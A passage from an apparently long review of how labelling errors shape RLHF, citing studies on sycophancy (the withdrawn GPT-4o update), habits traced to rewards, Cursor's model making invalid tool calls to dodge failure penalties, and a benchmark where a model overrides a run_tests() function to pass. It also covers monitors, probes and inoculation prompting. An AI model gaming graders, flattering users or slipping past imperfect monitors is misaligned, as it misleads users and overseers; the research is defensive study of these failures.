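Meta has since trained a chatbot on real users' reactions, with milder results. Users of its Meta AI app can mark a reply with a heart, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts.

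| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts. The larger gain in hearts is well established, but the smaller one could be from 1% to 19%. Most of the change was a more cheerful tone. The third version also said goodbye at the wrong moment, sometimes in every turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

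Han and colleagues traced the goodbyes to the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Users often left a heart at the end of a conversation they had enjoyed, so the goodbye may not have been the reason for it, but the reward model could not separate the two cases. About 0.1% of all messages had a heart, compared with about 0.2% of those containing "bye". That difference of a tenth of a percentage point was enough to roughly quadruple how often the model said goodbye.

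The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how many hearts users gave. The problem was treating a heart as a sign of a good reply. Because users were assigned at random and only one weight differed, this experiment is the clearest evidence from a live product that a flaw in user feedback changes a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the replies got worse, because the helpfulness scores came from another reward model and no one checked which hearts were deserved.

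### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

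The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that users sometimes favour more agreeable replies. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the thumbs-based reward scores flattering replies 0.24 points higher than others, and the primary reward scores them 0.2 points lower. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.24-point advantage means a 56% chance of winning instead of 50%, which is as large as any effect that Sharma and colleagues found. With users' preferences unchanged, flattering replies score 0.11 points lower overall if the primary reward has 80% of the weight, and 0.02 points higher if it has half.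 Using the formula for ideal training from earlier with $\beta = 0.05$, flattery that starts in 5% of replies falls to about 0.6% in the first case and rises to 7% in the second.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The user trial couldn't provide independent evidence because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on users' preferences between replies. If users tended to reward flattery, the same bias would raise the score in both training and testing.

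It is unknown how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The update also included fresher data, changes to memory and other changes, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have played a part. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, which fits the effect of user profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured. It gave no results from training runs that left out one change at a time. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training techniques and standing instructions, and better safeguards, which would address several possible causes.

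### Habits traced to a reward

Developers have traced some later habits more precisely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Two thirds of these mentions came from the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style used in 2.5% of all replies. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT.

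OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Training applied this reward only in the Nerdy condition, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion outside it. OpenAI thinks the mentions spread partly because some of the model's outputs became training examples for later stages. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it also mentioned goblins often.

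OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was based on human judgements, so this may not be a case of human labelling error. But it shows that a model can carry a rewarded habit into situations where nobody rewarded it. A developer who knows that raters make mistakes on one kind of prompt therefore can't assume that the resulting behaviour will be limited to those prompts.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on how users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports two behaviours caused by how Cursor turned those responses into rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer therefore learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask unnecessary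 questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written.

The users' judgements may have been sound in both cases. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures, and the second by changing the reward after monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people trying to get work done notice when a model doesn't help. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly, but less so for personal advice, where a user may be happy with a bad answer for a long time.

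Published cases like these probably overrepresent habits that are easy to see. Users complained about ChatGPT's overfamiliar tone, a safety researcher noticed the goblins, and a falling edit rate showed up on a chart. People would rarely report a wrong answer that had persuaded them.

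## What better labels buy

Developers can reduce labelling errors by asking several raters about each item, hiring experts, giving raters tools or cleaning the dataset afterwards. All of these methods remove scattered mistakes, but they vary in how well they remove mistakes that every rater makes, which are the ones a policy is most likely to exploit. Better labels also don't always produce a better policy, at least within a normal amount of training.

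### More raters

Suppose each rater is wrong 16% of the time, as the agreement formula implied for OpenAI's early raters, and that their errors are independent. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of the raters are, which has probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

With $e = 0.16$ this is 6.9%, and a majority of five is wrong 3.2% of the time.

If each rater is wrong on 16% of items and half of those errors are shared, every rater picks the wrong reply on the same 8% of items. Each rater makes the other half of the errors independently, on 8.7% of the remaining items.

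| Raters per item | All errors independent | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 8.5% |
| No limit | 0% | 8% |

In the second case, about 94% of the errors that remain after five raters vote are shared, because voting removes most of the random errors but leaves the predictable ones.

Even when errors are independent, repeat ratings are often a poor use of money. In Angluin and Laird's analysis, a label's value for learning is proportional to $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. One rater's label is worth 0.46 of a perfect one, while a majority label from three raters is worth 0.74 but costs three times as much. If new items are cheap, the same money buys single labels on three different items, worth 1.39 in total, or nearly twice as much as the majority label.

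Repeat ratings make more sense when a developer needs particular labels to be right. In the earlier example where 1% of outputs were bad, 84% of the rejections were wrong. If two more raters judged only the 59,000 rejected outputs and the majority decided, that share would fall to about 34%, and the total number of labels would rise by 12%.

### Better-informed raters

Experts make fewer mistakes from ignorance, but they still get many hard questions wrong. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that experts correctly answer 89.8% of questions on MMLU, a broad academic test, and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. On some specialised physics problems, even people who have or are studying for a PhD get up to 40% wrong.

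What raters can look up may matter as much as who they are. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same annotators checked three comparable sets of preference data under different conditions. A reward model that scored 71.0 on average across several benchmarks gained 0.4 points when the annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, and 1.1 points when they also saw AI-written notes on what a good reply needed. It gained 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and AI assistants, with instructions to look up facts and have code run.

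Without any checking, the three sets produced scores up to 0.6 points apart, so chance could explain the gain of 0.4 but not the gain of 3.2. Tools like these help with errors that voting can't fix, such as crowdworkers all approving a broken link because none of them clicked it.

### AI critiques

Raters can also get help from a model that points out problems. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to do this for code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, so that they knew which errors a reviewer should find. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent around fifty minutes reviewing each program and caught far fewer of these bugs than CriticGPT. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone,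 and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT found fault, a contractor who saw the critique confirmed a serious problem 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down as heavily only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates the benefit of the critiques because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of all the answers, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of the total, the same share that second raters found without critiques.

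The ideal test would compare policies trained on labels made with and without help from critic models, but McAleese and colleagues considered it too expensive. They warn that critics could remove some human biases and add new consistent ones, which might make RLHF worse.

There is some evidence that raters adopt a model's views. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled text for subjective tasks, some of them while seeing a model's suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels shifted towards the model's. When the researchers used these assisted labels to grade the model, its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. A developer relying on agreement between people and the model would have thought the model had become much more accurate.

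A critic that every rater uses can therefore turn independent errors into shared ones. Suppose critiques lower each rater's error rate from 16% to 10%, but half of the remaining errors come from the critic and affect everyone. With three raters per item, the critiques lower the majority vote's error rate from 6.9% to 5.8%, but with five they raise it from 3.2% to 5.1%.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are given a model's answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model. It mentions the alternative of collecting labels from people and models separately and then combining them, which should keep their errors more independent. The benefit of assistance can also wear off, as in one experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where raters got better at the task and assistance no longer helped them.

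### Cleaning a finished dataset

Many developers start from labels collected by someone else. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used eight reward models to judge every pair in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. All eight disagreed with the human label on 7% of pairs, and five to seven disagreed on another 19%. Three annotators then reviewed 160 pairs and explained their choices, which could also include "both are good" or "both are bad".

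When all eight models disagreed with the label, the annotators often did too. Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of those cases to plain mistakes by the original rater. When the annotators disagreed with each other, it was usually because the question was subjective or they had different standards for a good reply. Pairs marked "both are bad" mostly contained two harmful, false or irrelevant replies, so the original rater had to choose arbitrarily.

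Yeh and colleagues designed a cleaning method around these causes. It reverses a label if all eight models disagree with it, and keeps most disputed pairs because they may reflect real differences in taste. It also removes 31% of the pairs in the harmlessness part of the dataset. Only one to three models agree with the label on these pairs, which often contain two bad replies.

Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons against the same model trained on the original data, with GPT-4o judging their responses to 100 prompts. Including ties makes the advantage look larger than it is, but the two models would have won equally often only if 54% of the comparisons were ties. With three other training methods, the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 71% to 73% of the time.

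A second result is weaker evidence of better labels than it appears. The model trained on the original data correctly predicted 72% of the labels in its test set, and the model trained on cleaned data correctly predicted 83% of the labels in its own. But the second test set had also been cleaned, and removing hard cases makes labels easier to predict whether or not they are more accurate. The method also can't correct a bias that the reward models share with human raters, and GPT-4o may share that bias too.

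Yeh and colleagues recommend letting raters choose "both are bad". They also suggest asking raters to recheck labels that every reward model contradicts, and assigning more raters to pairs on which the models disagree.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used human checking to guide a much larger clean-up, covering 40 million pairs from public sources. People verified a small set, and models then labelled similar pairs using the verified ones as examples. In a test of the first round, filtering by models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the models human-verified examples added 0.9 points to the score from model filtering alone. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the starting model.

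The clean-up also seems to have reduced a systematic error. On the hardest part of one benchmark, where style favours the worse reply, the new 8-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 86.5% of the time, compared with 49.3% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. The new model also had far more data, but quantity alone is unlikely to explain the difference, given the failure of the uncurated pairs. Checkers can evidently reduce a bias that most labels share if they have better information than the original labellers.

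### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed labelling budget between correct labels, at one unit each, and labels from a small, error-prone model, at a tenth of a unit each. They trained Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones, using question-answering tasks with two possible answers. The table shows the best result at each budget.

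| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At a budget of 257, the best mix spent about half the money on cheap labels and half on correct ones. Mallen and Belrose explain that cheap labels move the model in the right direction at first, but after enough of them, another cheap label improves it little and a correct one is worth more.

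Random errors alone probably wouldn't produce this pattern. In one experiment, the cheap labels were 70% accurate. By Angluin and Laird's rule, ten such labels are worth about 1.6 nearly perfect ones if the errors are random, so cheap labels should give better results at any budget. The rule is only a guide, because it undervalues labels that contain no errors. Cheap labels more likely do worse at large budgets because the small model's mistakes are systematic, and adding more of its labels can't correct them.

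Using the correct labels on the items the model was least sure about raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257, which was within the margin of error, and made no difference at 1,025. Larger models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on MMLU after only ten correct examples, so cheap labels brought no further improvement. When labels serve to bring out what a capable model already knows, their quality may therefore matter more than their number.

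A developer could also avoid questions that people often get wrong. Hase and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B on either high-school or college science questions and tested it on college ones. They assumed that labels for college questions are wrong twice as often, and found that the high-school questions gave better results once 10% of their labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong. With correct labels, easy questions across four datasets usually provided 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard ones did. This share shrinks as the gap in difficulty grows. When the model learned from examples in its prompt, the share was 74% for eighth-grade questions and 57% for third-grade ones.

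All of these tests used questions with known answers. The same methods are much less certain to work on questions whose answers nobody can judge. Leaving out hard items removes the wrong labels that favour a policy of predicting ratings, but the remaining labels don't favour the intended policy either.

### Correcting examples instead of rewarding answers

Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, which can also be wrong. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested what happens when both the examples and the comparisons are unreliable. In most of their experiments, a small model produced both to train a larger one on tasks such as school maths and database queries.

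The larger model outperformed the examples it had learned from, but further training with DPO on comparisons brought little or no improvement. DPO did help when the comparisons were always correct. When they were unreliable, a small penalty for drifting from the starting model let the model learn the comparisons' mistakes, while a large penalty kept it too close to the starting model to unlearn the mistakes in the examples.

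Ye and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to correct the examples. They split the examples in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model write new answers for the half it hadn't seen. The unreliable judge then chose between the old answer and the new one. After replacing up to 15% of the examples, they trained a fresh model on the result and repeated the process. This method beat DPO in all four settings with simulated judges.

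They argue that the examples improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. This is true if the old and new answers are equally good. If 60% of the old answers and 40% of the new ones are correct, and their errors are independent, the judge must pick the better answer about 69% of the time for the examples to improve. Replacing examples without a judge made the model worse.

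The method also beat DPO with human judges, who spent a minute or two writing each of 1,000 example answers and less than a minute on each comparison. Ye and colleagues note that people could compare these answers fairly reliably despite the time limit, so this was a mild test. The researchers didn't try reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Retraining from scratch probably limits how far a judge's bias can build up, but a judge who likes confident answers would still gradually fill the example set with such answers.

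### When accuracy and policy quality part

Two lines of work show that better labels do not always lead to a better policy. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of video clips, and the majority choice became the label. For comparison, a program labelled pairs using the true reward.

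In the first round, the crowd's labels matched the program's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Yet policies trained on the crowd's labels did better on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues credit the crowd's use of ties. At that stage the walker moved almost at random, and the program recorded even a trivial difference in reward as a clear preference. The crowd could call such a pair equal, which counted as a mismatch, so a mismatch was not always an error by the crowd.

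By the last round of feedback the order had reversed, and policies trained on the program's labels earned 96% of the best achievable return for standing, compared with 61% for those trained on the crowd's. The gaps for walking and running were smaller. Agreement within the crowd had risen from 0.1 to 0.45 on a scale that corrects for chance, so one could not have detected from agreement that the crowd's labels had become less useful than correct ones.

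Selecting pairs by agreement didn't help either. The table shows the return after one round of training on 100 pairs, as a share of the return achieved with the true reward.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

People agree most on pairs where one response is clearly better, and these pairs may teach a reward model little. A developer who keeps only unanimous labels gets a cleaner but possibly less useful dataset.

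The second line of work concerns the reward model. Its accuracy measures whether it ranks outputs correctly, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose one reward model always scores good answers 0.51 and bad ones 0.49, and uses the rest of its range on outputs the policy never writes. Another scores them 1 and 0 but reverses the scores on 20% of prompts. On average, good answers score 0.02 higher than bad ones with the first model and 0.6 higher with the second. The policy learns thirty times as fast from the second, but it also learns to give bad answers on a fifth of the prompts.

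Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* The time training needs to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, which measures how much scores vary among the policy's own outputs. If the variance falls by a factor of a thousand, the minimum training time becomes ten times longer. They also show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast if it gives a high score to one very good output.

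One experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with different reward models, using an existing reward model as the true standard. A perfectly accurate reward model with deliberately compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than ordinary reward models that ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. After one round of training, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores, and negatively with its accuracy. The negative correlation partly reflects the choice of reward models, since there were only six and one had been built to be accurate but slow to raise the reward.

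Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall as the policy exploited their errors. Accuracy is enough for a developer who generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because that choice depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers.

Benchmark gains like those in *Skywork-Reward-V2* therefore don't lead directly to better policies. Lv and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since their most accurate reward model produced a policy only slightly better than the second most accurate one did.

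### Do better raters only change which errors pay?

In *Appendices*, Cotra considers a developer who has well-informed people judge how a model treats less informed ones. A model might answer questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, for example, while people who know better reward it for honesty. The developer could repeat this in steps, with sixth graders judging answers to third graders, ninth graders judging answers to sixth graders, and so on. The developer would hope that the model learns to always be honest, in case someone wiser is judging.

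Cotra accepts that using wiser judges would stop some kinds of deception. But a capable model would know that the developer can't keep finding wiser ones, and could act as if the best available judges were always watching. It would still get more reward by exploiting those judges' errors. In her example of a model trained by the medieval Church, hiring the Church's best scholars wouldn't have made honesty about the Earth's motion the best strategy.

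The results on shared errors support her claim. Voting can't correct a mistake that every rater makes, experts still get many hard questions wrong, and critics can introduce new errors. Her claim is weaker as an account of every remaining error, because training favors an error only if it gets more reward than honesty does. In the earlier example, raters approved 60% of confident bluffs and 20% of honest admissions of ignorance. If better raters approved only 15% of bluffs, the policy would get more approval by admitting ignorance, even though some bluffs would still succeed. Egashira and colleagues found a similar threshold when their models stopped exploiting a trigger that worked only half the time.

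Better labels can therefore remove some incentives completely, and lower error rates slow the growth of others, as in the replicator model. Incentives are most likely to survive on questions where even the best raters can't tell a bluff from a good answer. Cotra expects asking a model for evidence to work well in mathematics and physics, where people can check it easily, and less well in areas like policy or economics.

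None of these studies tested Cotra's claim directly. A researcher could do so by training one policy on crowdworkers' ratings and another on experts' ratings, using questions whose answers only the researcher knows. If Cotra is right, the policy trained on experts' ratings would make fewer of the errors that crowdworkers miss and more of those that experts miss.

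## Interventions other than better labels, compared

Developers can also keep the faulty labels and change how training uses them. They can limit how far the policy moves, change the instructions under which it earns faulty rewards, or search its outputs for exploits during training and penalise or discard what they find. These methods differ mainly in how much the developer has to know about the errors. Limiting how far the policy moves requires no knowledge of them, but it reduces learning from correct labels as well as wrong ones.

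### Stopping before the reward model goes wrong

A reward model is usually most accurate on outputs like those the raters judged, and becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human comparisons are expensive, they treated one large reward model's scores as the true reward. They used these scores to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the true reward.

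The true reward rose at first and later fell, even while the smaller reward models' scores kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward roughly follows

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The first formula applies to generating $n$ answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, and the second to reinforcement learning. The constant $a$ reflects the initial gain, and $b$ reflects how quickly the reward model's flaws reduce that gain. In the first formula, the true reward peaks at $a^2/4b$ when $d = a/2b$, so halving $b$ doubles both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

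All the labels in this experiment were correct, because the large reward model defined which reply was better. The smaller models still generalised badly from them, so even perfect labels don't prevent over-optimisation. More labels and larger reward models both reduced it.

Random error alone probably can't explain the fall in true reward. True reward can keep rising when errors are independent of it and extreme values of both are rare. A fall requires errors that are more extreme or that depend on the output.

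A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose the reward model scores unhelpful answers 0, good answers 1, and flattering wrong answers 1.5. The exact solution for ideal training, given earlier, produces these shares:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Unhelpful | Good | Flattering but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 76% | 21% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
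| 0.1 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

Good answers become more common at first because the starting model already gives them fairly often. As the penalty weakens, the flattering answers become more common because their higher score outweighs their rarity. Average measured reward rises at every step, so a developer needs another check on quality to know when to stop.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a drift penalty did not measurably change the true reward at a given distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

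Later work extends these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly in proportion to

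$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. More labels therefore don't help a policy that the penalty already holds back, and a weaker penalty doesn't help when there are too few labels. If labels are the limit, increasing them from 33,000 to 330,000 would improve performance by only about 10%.

Developers can also average the scores of several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss from their individual flaws shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of models. But if the models share a bias, training approaches the policy that the biased average favours. Reward models trained on the same raters' labels would share those raters' biases.

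### When a drift penalty is worth its cost

Some developers have dropped the drift penalty for tasks with automatic graders because it slows learning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without the penalty on school maths problems. ("Reward hacking" means earning reward by exploiting flaws in it.) One grader was a rule that checked the final answer and its format, and the other was a small AI judge. The table shows the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models on new problems.

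| Grader | Model size | Before training | No penalty | Drift penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The penalty did not help with the rule, and it lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. With the AI judge, it prevented a collapse in the larger model. Without the penalty, models learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up formatting tags.

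Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which penalises steep changes in reward instead of how far the policy drifts. They argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change in the policy changes the reward a lot, while good behaviour earns a similar reward across a wider range of policies. The method added little computing time. It also beat the alternatives when the reward model was trained on preferences between replies. In that setting, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with it won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, against 52.8% with a drift penalty and 44.2% with neither.

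GPT-4.1 Nano supplied those preferences and also judged the results, so replies that matched its biases would have been scored as better. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a wrong behaviour if that behaviour's reward peak is broad. A habit such as trusting confident answers might well produce a broad peak, because it raises the reward for many different replies.

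### Why restraint needs some help

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a limit on all methods that use only the policy and the grader's verdicts. Suppose a grader approves two kinds of answer, X and Y. X could be correct and Y wrong, or the reverse. The training record looks the same in both cases, so a method that relies only on this record must act the same in both. If it suppresses wrong answers in one case, it suppresses correct answers in the other. Drift penalties and gradient regularisation can still work when exploits are rare at first or have narrow peaks, but they aren't guaranteed to.

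More information about correctness removes this limit. Moya and colleagues audit some of the approved answers and use the wrong ones to correct training. They allow only corrections that don't change how fast the overall approval rate grows. If the grader approves every correct answer, any probability the correction takes from approved wrong answers must then go to correct ones.

One experiment tested auditing on a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were right. After ordinary training, the grader approved 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every approved answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The audits were always right, and the wrong answers all had much the same cause. Human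 mistakes are more varied, so a developer would probably have to audit more answers.

### Changing the instructions

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead of the labels. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) gives the example of training data full of programs that pass the one visible test but fail on other inputs. The developer adds a request for exactly that kind of program to each training prompt, then leaves the request out when people use the model. Because the flawed program now follows the instructions, approving it is no longer an error. Training therefore puts less pressure on the model to write such programs when nobody asks for them.

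The researchers, several of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tried inoculation prompting in four settings where models learned by imitating flawed examples. They trained one model only on programs that cheated on the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it still solved more problems after training than before, presumably because it had learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

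Another model learned maths from conversations in which the user was always right, and as a side effect began to agree with users who were wrong. Most prompts that told it to treat the user's solution as correct reduced this sycophancy, but small changes in wording mattered. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

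A developer has to know about a flaw to describe it in a prompt. The more strongly a prompt brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it tended to protect, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, so a developer can compare prompts in advance. Protection may weaken with longer training, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave on request.

The behaviour can also return if a later prompt resembles the one used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on data that made them identify as Hitler. After inoculation, none did so without a system prompt, but 90% did when the inoculation prompt was present. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the English request with a new token that users can't type. In one test, typing the English request brought back misaligned answers 32% of the time after a standard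 form of inoculation, but only 0.1% of the time after inoculation with the token. The method failed on sycophancy, however, and Africa and Holmes conclude that it hides bad behaviour instead of deleting it.

They also report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and, as a backup measure, in training Claude Mythos Preview. A 2025 Anthropic study of reinforcement learning had found that inoculation prompting kept models that learned to cheat on programming tasks from becoming more broadly misaligned. Anders points out in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* that some misalignment and cheating remained. Anders proposes that, before reinforcement learning begins, developers give the model a harmless wish to score well on the current task. They would later satisfy that wish by promising the model full marks whatever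 it does. The essay presents no test of this idea.

### A side-by-side benchmark

*Steering RL Training* compares several interventions for the same flaw. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote Python solutions to 992 programming problems. A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for using the right format. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but not that a program could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. A wrong program that did this earned full marks, so the model could produce a false positive at any time.

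Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this loophole in 0.09% of answers. It found the loophole in every run without an intervention, typically within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it exploited the loophole in 79% of its answers to new problems, and in another 14% it replaced the tests but also solved the problem.

The researchers then added monitors that flag suspected exploits. They either penalized a flagged answer by 3 points or left it out of the training update, a method they call screening. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept exploitation near zero and screening kept it to 0.9%. Screening did slightly worse because it discards exploits without discouraging related behavior. It didn't remove answers that replaced the tests but were otherwise correct. The model kept producing these answers, and exploitation gradually rose along with them.

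To imitate imperfect monitors, the researchers flipped 10% or 30% of the perfect monitor's verdicts at random. With the 90%-accurate monitor, the penalty left an average of 15% exploitation, nearly all of it from one of three runs. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, but using it with a penalty left no exploitation in any of three runs.

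The rewards help to explain the failed run. A missed exploit earned 3.5 points and a flagged one 0.5, so with a 90%-accurate monitor the average was

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

A wrong but honest answer earned only 0.5 points unless the monitor flagged it by mistake, so exploiting the loophole earned more than failing honestly. After accounting for mistaken flags, any penalty above 3.75 points would have reversed this, but it would also have punished wrongly flagged answers more heavily.

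An honest attempt with success probability $s$ earned $0.2 + 3s$ points on average, allowing for mistaken flags. This equals 0.8 when $s$ is 20%, about how often the model solved the training problems at the start. So whether a run ended in exploitation may have depended on whether the model found the loophole before it got better at programming.

Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, was right about half the time during training. It flagged 85% to 95% of exploits, so it still gave some protection when combined with a penalty, but it also flagged many honest answers. With screening, two of its three runs ended in exploitation.

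Coding performance also fell as monitors got less accurate, though models trained with a perfect monitor solved more new problems than a model trained without the loophole. At the same accuracy, screening reduced performance by 2.3 percentage points less than a penalty did. When a monitor wrongly flags an honest answer, screening only discards it, while a penalty teaches the model to avoid good code.

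Inoculation prompting gave inconsistent protection. The prompts ranged from a statement that passing the tests was the only goal to an explicit description of the loophole. After training, some runs showed little exploitation under ordinary prompts, while others showed almost as much as runs without inoculation. The most protective prompt also reduced coding performance the most.

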